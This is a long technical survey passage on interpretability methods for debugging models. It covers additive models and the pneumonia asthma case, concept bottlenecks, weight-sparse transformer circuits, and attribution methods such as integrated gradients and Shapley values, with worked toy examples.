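A developer can repair the additive model without retraining it, by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Training centres each term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for such edits and tries it on a pneumonia model. The edits removed the asthma effect and smoothed the age curve between 81 and 87, because the predicted likelihood of death had jumped by 4.89% from age 86 to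 87.

*Interpretability, Then What?* acknowledges that setting asthma's effect to zero is a conservative edit, since asthma presumably raises risk in patients who don't receive intensive care. Developers can't estimate the size of that increase from the data, because so few patients with asthma went without the treatment. The edited model will probably do slightly worse on held-out patients, whose records contain the same misleading pattern, so developers have to be willing to keep the edit despite a lower test score.

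Deleting the asthma column and training again is a different operation and may only move the fault. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a linear model with a squared-error loss predicts risk from asthma and wheezing alone. Asthma has a weight of −0.5 and wheezing a weight of 0. Suppose also that 80% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. Without the asthma column, training gives wheezing a weight of

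$$-0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.05) = -0.375,$$

so three quarters of the effect has moved to wheezing. Worse, it now applies to wheezing patients who don't have asthma, and the original model had scored them correctly.

The real pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, so this could easily happen there. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining will change the curves of correlated variables. Setting a term to zero avoids this because it leaves the other terms unchanged. But correlated variables may already have shared the effect, in which case a patient with asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower predicted risk from the chronic lung disease term. A developer who finds one bad term therefore has reason to check the terms for correlated variables too.

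Adding a variable sometimes works better. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes adding one that is highly correlated with asthma, and predicts that after retraining, asthma by itself would raise the risk. For instance, a variable that recorded intensive care could account for the effect of that treatment. But nobody knows at admission who will get intensive care, so the developers would have to enter the same value for every new patient.

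Restricting a model's form can itself produce a suspicious term. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of children in coastal Virginia, compared a linear baseline with sparse models that included pairs of variables. In the baseline, the air pollutant sulphur dioxide appeared to protect against asthma attacks. In the sparse models, its relative risk was 10% higher and the protective effect disappeared, possibly because those models allowed for interactions with temperature and other pollutants. A developer who saw only the baseline might have looked for a fault in the data.

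### Rudin's argument for constrained models

Rudin wants developers to use constrained models in high-stakes areas such as medicine and criminal justice, partly because explanations added after training can misrepresent the model. If an explanation matched the model on every case, developers wouldn't need the original model. So a simpler explanation must be wrong on some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, a developer puzzled by one prediction can't tell whether that case is among the other 10%. The developer also has to debug both the model and its explanation.

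She also denies that readable models generally predict worse when a table's columns are meaningful. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 items. Rudin reports that three rules do about as well. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Long questionnaires also create faults. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake.

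Her experience of predicting failures in New York City's power grid is more relevant to debugging. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. She made much larger gains by reading the results, finding problems in the data and building better variables. If that is typical, comparing models on a fixed dataset understates the value of readability, because a readable model's advantage comes when developers use its results to improve the data and variables.

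To explain why accurate readable models might be common, Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all the models whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the family of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss and $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss. Limited data usually can't single out one model, so the set may be large and its members may differ a lot. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin offers this as a theory that still needs support. The theory gives developers a reason to look for a readable model, but they may not find one.

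If the Rashomon set is large, meaning many models fit equally well, a developer can often find one that doesn't use a suspicious variable. But two equally accurate models may rely on different patterns, so a fault in the readable one only suggests that the other may have it too. The project team of the 1990s was probably right that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, but they inferred this from a different model.

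### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Method | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
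| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On both tasks, the additive model with pairs did at least as well as the unconstrained methods, but the comparison did not include neural networks. On the same pneumonia data, the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC, slightly more than the additive model's lead of 0.014. The networks had led by 0.09 on another dataset, which Caruana and colleagues did not use. The test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 470 probably died, so a single AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.01, although comparisons on the same patients are more precise.

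Recent work mostly supports Rudin on ordinary tabular data, although the most accurate models are starting to outperform interpretable ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, but relies on earlier studies for this comparison. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) calls additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets.

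Boosted trees are no longer clearly the best comparison. *TabTune* (2025) tested tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables, and found them typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In the ranking published by *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular models, the top fifteen entries are all neural networks or boosted trees. No method dominates the benchmark, since even the leading entry came first on only one dataset.

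These results suggest that using an additive model now lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on a typical tabular dataset. This estimate is rough because it combines comparisons made on different datasets. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, a drop of 2 to 4 points would mean 20 to 40 more wrong predictions, which is serious. But the estimate assumes that the test data represent the data the model will be used on, and the asthma case shows how badly that assumption can fail.

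Additive models do much worse when the answer depends on several variables jointly. For example, an alarm might sound when an odd number of three independent switches are on, with each switch on half the time. Knowing the state of one or two switches doesn't help predict the alarm, so even an additive model with a term for every pair would do no better than guessing. A three-level decision tree gets every case right. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* identifies data dominated by such higher-order interactions as the case where additive models trade performance for readability. The sparse models in the Virginia asthma study also did less well than neural networks.

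Rudin's argument depends on each column of the data having a meaning, so it does not apply to images, sound or raw text. A pixel of an X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so a curve for that pixel would explain nothing, and adding up 50,000 such curves would not detect pneumonia. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that convolutional networks, the kind most used for images, far outperform other models in computer vision but remain hard to interpret. Developers who work with images therefore need to restrict the network itself, as the next section describes.

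Even on tabular data, an additive model can still be hard to read. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that models made of separate parts are harder to understand than sparse or simulatable ones. The hospital readmission model had 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. At a minute per term's chart, reading it would take more than 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's score. For a patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top six terms were all drugs given on the last visit, mostly for cancer and its treatment, and together they multiplied the odds by more than four. Sorting explains one prediction well, but a developer who reads only the top terms could miss a fault like the asthma term.

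### Do people catch a readable model's mistakes?

The asthma case is a single success, reported by researchers who build additive models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models help people. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two variables or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model's rounded predictions were the same in nearly every case, so only the presentation differed.

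The smaller model was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

The model works reasonably well for ordinary apartments but overvalues bathrooms. It predicts a price of $1,190,000 for a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, whose actual price was $649,000. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the model predicts about $1.5 million. They wanted to know who would correct these errors.

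In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's prediction of an apartment's price, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-variable model with its weights were much better than the others at guessing their model's predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging from the published test statistic, which made it the most simulatable model in Lipton's terms. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

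People who could see the model's weights corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not. The published variance tables imply a difference of about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million, which is small but in the wrong direction. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 750 participants and prices one tenth as high, where the difference was about $7,000 on $150,000. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear model with eight variables were poor at guessing its predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

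The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, asked for an estimate of every price before introducing the model. This allowed the researchers to measure how far people moved towards its advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

A value of 1 means adopting the model's prediction, and 0.5 means moving halfway toward it. Participants again did not move significantly further toward the small clear model's predictions than toward the large black box's. This time, seeing the model's weights did no detectable harm on the unusual apartments.

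Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction, which was too high. Those who could see the weights guessed it accurately and may have anchored on their guess. Or the extra numbers may have distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms, which people in the third experiment had a chance to notice before they saw the model. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-variable model. Half the participants got a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The message led people to correct the model more whether or not they saw the weights, and the harm from seeing the weights was no longer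 detectable.

Anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the effect, since it persisted without the guessing step. The researchers favour information overload, which fits the poor results of the eight-variable model but is less convincing for a formula with only three numbers. A formula may also justify the high price by showing that each bathroom is worth $350,000, a reason people don't get from seeing the price alone. The message does little to show which explanation is right, because it also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, which would help whatever the cause.

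The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so the results don't apply directly to developers. They also had to judge one prediction at a time, with the weights shown as an aid, whereas a developer can study the weights first and look for inputs that would make the model predict wrongly.

When they designed the experiments, the researchers saw the large weight on bathrooms and realised that the model would overprice a small apartment with several bathrooms. They wrote that debugging a black box in such detail would have been harder. The formula helped them find the error, but it made participants slightly worse at catching it. To find faults this way, developers probably have to go through a readable model's terms with someone who knows the subject before they look at individual predictions. For users who see one case at a time, an automatic warning about unusual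 inputs seems more likely to help than a display of the weights.

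## Can a neural network be built so that its developers can read it?

Nobody can read a network with millions of parameters one parameter at a time. Developers can instead design the network so that it must compute its answer through something people read easily, such as a curve or a named concept. They can also remove most of the connections, hoping that each of the network's behaviors will involve only a few of those that remain.

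### A small network for each input variable

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each input variable its own small network and adds up the outputs. This is a generalised additive model in which a network computes each curve, and all the networks train together.

The network for a patient's age might have a thousand weights, which would mean no more to a reader than those of Burrell's digit recogniser. But the network has only one input, so a developer can feed it every age from 18 to 100 and plot the 83 outputs instead of reading the weights. The chart shows everything the network does for those ages, so it can't be unfaithful. This only works because each variable has its own network. If one network took six variables with ten possible values each, there would be a million combinations to plot.

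Agarwal and colleagues found their models more accurate than logistic regression and short decision trees, and about as accurate as earlier additive models that build their curves from trees. The networks are more flexible than the tree-based models because developers can train one network for several related outcomes, or make the additive part a component of a larger network. Developers seem to have little reason to prefer the networks for a single table with a single outcome, and the networks are no more useful for images.

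### Named concepts in the middle

To grade arthritis from an X-ray, a doctor looks for things like bone spurs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that do this in two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, $g$, scores the image $x$ on each concept in a list that people wrote beforehand. The second stage, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone. The first stage is a deep network and no easier to read than any other, but the second can be as simple as a weighted sum.

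Suppose that a model grades knees from 0 to 4 using two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint:

$$\hat{y} = 0.5 + 1.2\,\hat{c}_{\text{spurs}} + 1.8\,\hat{c}_{\text{narrowing}}$$

For one X-ray, the concept scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The result is 1.76, which rounds to grade 2, but a radiologist had graded the knee 1. The developer asks her about the two concepts, and she says there are no bone spurs, only a shadow. When the developer sets the first score to 0, the result drops to 0.68, which rounds to 1.

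The correction fixes this patient's grade and shows that the fault is in the first stage. If the grade had still been wrong with both concepts right, the developer would have looked for a bad weight in $f$ or a concept missing from the list. An ordinary network can't be split this way. But the correction changes no parameters, so the model will presumably make the same mistake with the next shadow. To repair the model, the developer has to find more examples of shadows, or check the labels for bone spurs, and then retrain the first stage.

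*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports about the same error rates for its networks as for standard ones. The main drawback is the extra labeling, since each training image needs a label for every concept as well as the right answer. Ten concepts and 10,000 X-rays would require 100,000 extra labels. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, lists this requirement among the design's main limitations.

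### What a concept score can hide

Developers can train the two stages separately or together. In joint training, the loss has a part for the answer and a part for the concepts:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

If $\lambda$ is small, the loss depends more on the answer than on the concepts, so the first stage can lower it by using the concept scores to pass on other information.

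For example, suppose that several patients all have bone spurs. The first stage might give a score of 0.8 when the arthritis is moderate and 0.9 when it is severe. If the second stage computes $10\hat{c} - 6$, the grades are 2 and 3, both correct. Anyone reading the scores would take them for two fairly confident findings of bone spurs, but the first decimal place encodes the severity. If a developer knows that a patient with a score of 0.8 definitely has bone spurs and corrects the score to 1, the grade changes from 2, which was correct, to 4, which is wrong.

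Researchers call this leakage, and it can carry a spurious correlation as easily as useful information. A pneumonia model built this way could pass on information about the hospital in the decimals of its "cloudy lung" score, and a developer checking the list of concepts would see nothing wrong.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. The paper proposes adding the reverse requirement, that the concept should predict the unit's value. A simpler remedy is to train the second stage on the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so that it never learns to use the decimals. Either remedy may reduce accuracy, because leakage improves accuracy most when the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on.

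Even without leakage, a concept's score may not depend on the part of the image you would expect. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to identify which parts of the input determined each concept's score, and found nothing that corresponded to the concept's meaning. Those methods can also misrepresent what the network uses, so the finding gives reason to suspect a problem but doesn't prove there is one.

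### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a language model with a concept bottleneck. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts that people understand and to its training data. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, reports that the model has 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 concepts learned from labels. Users can overwrite the concept scores while the model runs.

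*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is a good result if it holds up, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of less training.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how a developer might use the concepts. When a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosives, the developer identifies the concepts behind the output, traces the output to training documents, and then suppresses those concepts. Like OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins, suppression stops the unwanted output without changing the model's parameters. It is more specific than the instruction because it acts on the concepts that drove the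 output.

There is much less independent evidence. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, but it diagrams the architecture and doesn't test whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. *Interpretability without actionability* tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary model and concluded that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. But it describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, while Guide Labs' own example is about explosives, so it is unclear how well the concepts suited the errors. Guide Labs published no training code, so outsiders can't train a version without the bottleneck for comparison.

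The named concepts also don't cover everything the model learned. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of further concepts that the model learned without labels, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding. Someone had to work out after training what each of them tracks, so their labels are again ex-post explanations.

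### Forcing most weights to zero

A list of concepts only helps if developers know in advance which concepts the model will need. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead restricted the connections in small language models that they trained on Python code.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a row of numbers for each token. The positions in the row are called channels. Each layer takes in some channels and adds its results to others. Some layers consist of neurons, which work on one token at a time. Other layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Normally every neuron connects to every channel.

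After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. This is meant to discourage superposition, because a model needs many connections to spread a concept over many units, and these models have few.

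To see whether this worked, they wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they pruned the model, that is, searched for the smallest part of it that could still do the task. Every node (a neuron, or a channel at the point where a layer uses it) got an on-off switch. A node that is off keeps its average activation whatever the input, so it carries no information about the case at hand. An optimiser then set the switches to minimise

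$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot \#\{\text{nodes left on}\},$$

much as a sparse linear model pays a charge for every variable. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The nodes left on, with the nonzero weights between them, are the circuit for that task.

At equal loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model of similar ability. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit for a task and left everything else intact, the model did the task very badly.

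### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the quotes has 12 nodes and nine connections.

In the first layer, one neuron has a positive activation for either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Much later in the network, an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight proportional to $e^{qk}$, where $q$ (the query) comes from the current token and $k$ (the key) from the earlier one. It then uses those weights to average a third number, the value, over the earlier tokens. In this circuit, the query is a positive constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotes, and the value comes from the neuron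 that records the type.

As a made-up example, suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. The opening quote gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 10)$, or about 0.94. If it is a double quote, the head's output is about +0.94 and the model closes with a double quote. A single quote would give about −0.94. Lipton would call this circuit simulatable, because a person can follow it from start to finish in a minute or two.

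The circuit for closing lists is more useful for debugging, because it led to a prediction about when the model would fail. Python lists can contain other lists, so a nested list may have to end with two brackets instead of one. One attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging an opening-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold. Say the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2 and correctly gets two closing brackets, while a flat list of the same length averages 0.1 and gets one. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05, and the model is expected to close it with only one bracket.

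Gao and colleagues tried this on the unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Reading the circuit had let the developers find a fault they had not yet seen in any output and predict which inputs would trigger it.

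### When pruning invents a circuit

A circuit describes the pruned model, but a developer wants to debug the original. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and repeated the main comparison. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third their advantage was smaller and less consistent.

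Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The original model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. An optimiser with enough nodes to choose from can apparently assemble behaviour that the model never had.

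In other cases a node had one role in the pruned model and another in the original. Pruning could also keep a shortcut instead of the method the original model used. For sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", Drori pruned only on pairs of names of opposite gender, so a circuit could always get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model got 81% of those sentences right. A developer who relied on such a circuit would report a fault that the original model doesn't have.

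Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, though he concedes they may be less faithful. His results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also don't undermine the bracket circuit much, because a prediction based on it held in the unpruned model. Testing a circuit's predictions that way is probably more useful to a developer than having a small circuit.

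Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than task circuits. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

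That is a big difference, and the true share may be higher because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. But about 85% of the working weights still have no description. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model trains in a day, an equally capable sparse model would take between three months and nearly three years on the same hardware. Part of the reason is that graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers very quickly and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

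At a fixed size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the loss of capability and this difficulty as open problems.

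Training a dense model and deleting weights afterwards would take much less compute than training a sparse model from the start. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this approach on image models and found that it didn't help. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had of the original ones. The restriction may have to apply during training, though results from image models may not hold for language models.

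Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every layer. The loss rewarded good output when one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. If this works, a developer can find a unit in the readable sparse model, change it, and transfer the change to the dense model that people use.

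In one test, they gave both models a string with a double quote and set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote. When they translated this change into the dense model, a closing single quote became far more likely. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked and the dense model had four layers, so the idea is promising but far from a working tool.

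### Small circuits in a model too large to read

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. They had picked ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone might find it just by following connections. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other units involved in the task have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already having examples of the task.

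A developer debugging a known symptom can prune the model for that symptom and may get a circuit small enough to understand. Looking for unknown problems would require reading the whole model, and at one second per weight, ten million nonzero weights would take almost four months without a break. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of what the models compute remain uninterpreted. So a weight-sparse model is not simulatable as a whole, even though some of its circuits are.

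Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of weights, makes it easier to follow a model's computation for a single token. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, at most eight of which can be active for any token. A developer therefore has at most 40 active neurons to examine per token, whereas inneratom-ai calculated 320 per layer for an ordinary Qwen model. The neurons are also easier to describe. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether a passage would activate it with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

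Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 neurons were enough to nearly reproduce the model's confidence in "eat" as the next word of "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The median for 15 other sentences was 12 neurons. They found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply here too. They did check one neuron, which seemed to represent hunger, by forcing it strongly negative. This made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The model still has 40,960 neurons, and its attention heads are no easier to read than usual.

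Developers may be able to get small circuits without training a model specially for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, almost fully accounted for its choice between singular and plural verbs. This figure counts neurons, not connections, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 16-fold difference. But a circuit of 200 neurons in a model that people already use may well be more useful to a developer than a circuit of 12 in a model that can only write children's stories.

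## How is a single prediction explained by its inputs?

Most developers debug models that weren't designed to be interpretable, and they often start from one output that looks wrong. They can then compute an attribution, which scores each input variable by how much it contributed to that output. They don't have to interpret the model's weights to do this, and some methods only require running the model on altered inputs. But contribution has more than one definition, and different definitions can give quite different scores.

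A toy model shows the differences. It computes a patient's risk score from fever, $x_1$, and age, $x_2$. Both variables run from 0 (no fever, youngest patients) to 1 (highest fever, oldest patients):

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2$$

For a very old patient with a very high fever, both variables are 1 and the score is 6. Fever alone accounts for two of the six points, age alone for one, and the combination for the other three. Any method that produces one number per variable has to divide those three points somehow.

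### Gradients and saliency maps

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead kept the parameters fixed and computed the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. In a linear model, the weights show how much each pixel matters. A network isn't linear, but for images very close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves almost as if it were:

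$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for a class such as "dog", and $w$ contains a number for each colour value of each pixel. A saliency map shows each pixel with a brightness given by the largest of its three numbers, ignoring signs. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, which requires very little computation.

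In the toy model, the gradient is $2 + 3x_2 = 5$ for fever and $1 + 3x_1 = 4$ for age. Developers often turn gradients into contributions by multiplying each one by the variable's value. Both values are 1 here, so the contributions are also 5 and 4. They add up to 9 rather than the score of 6 because the three points for the combination are counted for both fever and age.

The gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A developer can easily run into this problem when explaining a predicted probability close to 1, because the probability has almost no room left to rise.

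Saliency maps also tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a coarser alternative, Grad-CAM, which usually works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel of that layer is a small map of where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM makes a heat map by averaging the gradient of the class score over each channel, adding up the channels with these averages as weights, and setting negative totals to zero. If the layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell of the heat map covers about 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray. The heat map can point to a corner of the image but is too coarse to outline a small metal token.

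### Integrated gradients

To get past flat stretches, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan measure the gradient at many points between a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and the actual input $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the change in the variable:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

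Suppose the baseline in the toy model is (0, 0), a very young patient with no fever. The points on the line are then $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so the attributions are

$$\text{fever: } \int_0^1 (2 + 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3.5, \qquad \text{age: } \int_0^1 (1 + 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2.5.$$

These add up to 6, with the three shared points split equally. For any network with reasonably smooth outputs, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

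Computers replace the integral with a sum over steps, and developers can use completeness to check whether they have used enough steps. With ten steps, the toy attributions are 3.65 and 2.65, which add up to 6.3. With 100 steps, they add up to 6.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

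The straight line is only one possible path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that attributions along other paths are also complete. If fever rises first and age second, fever gets 2 points and age gets 4. In the opposite order, fever gets 5 and age gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable variables alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. However, they prove that it is the only method that meets certain other sets of requirements.

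### Shapley values

Averaging over the two orders gives fever (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and age (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. These are the Shapley values, which come from game theory. Players join a game one at a time, and each player's share is the average of what they add over all possible orders. For $n$ variables, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

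$N$ is the set of all variables, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the variables in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because the toy model has a simple form. They disagree in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole output of 1. The Shapley values are one half each. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it.

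The main practical problem is computation time. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the variables, and $n$ variables have $2^n$ subsets. The toy model has four subsets, but the pneumonia data has 46 variables, so explaining one patient's score would take more than two years at a million model runs per second.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 ways to compute or estimate Shapley values without going through every order of the variables. Some use the model's form. In a linear model with independent variables, for example, the Shapley value of variable $j$ is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. Fast exact methods also exist for models made of decision trees. For other models, developers can sample some of the orders. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, however, a single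 order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs in total.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of estimates. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, modifies an earlier method called LIME.

### LIME

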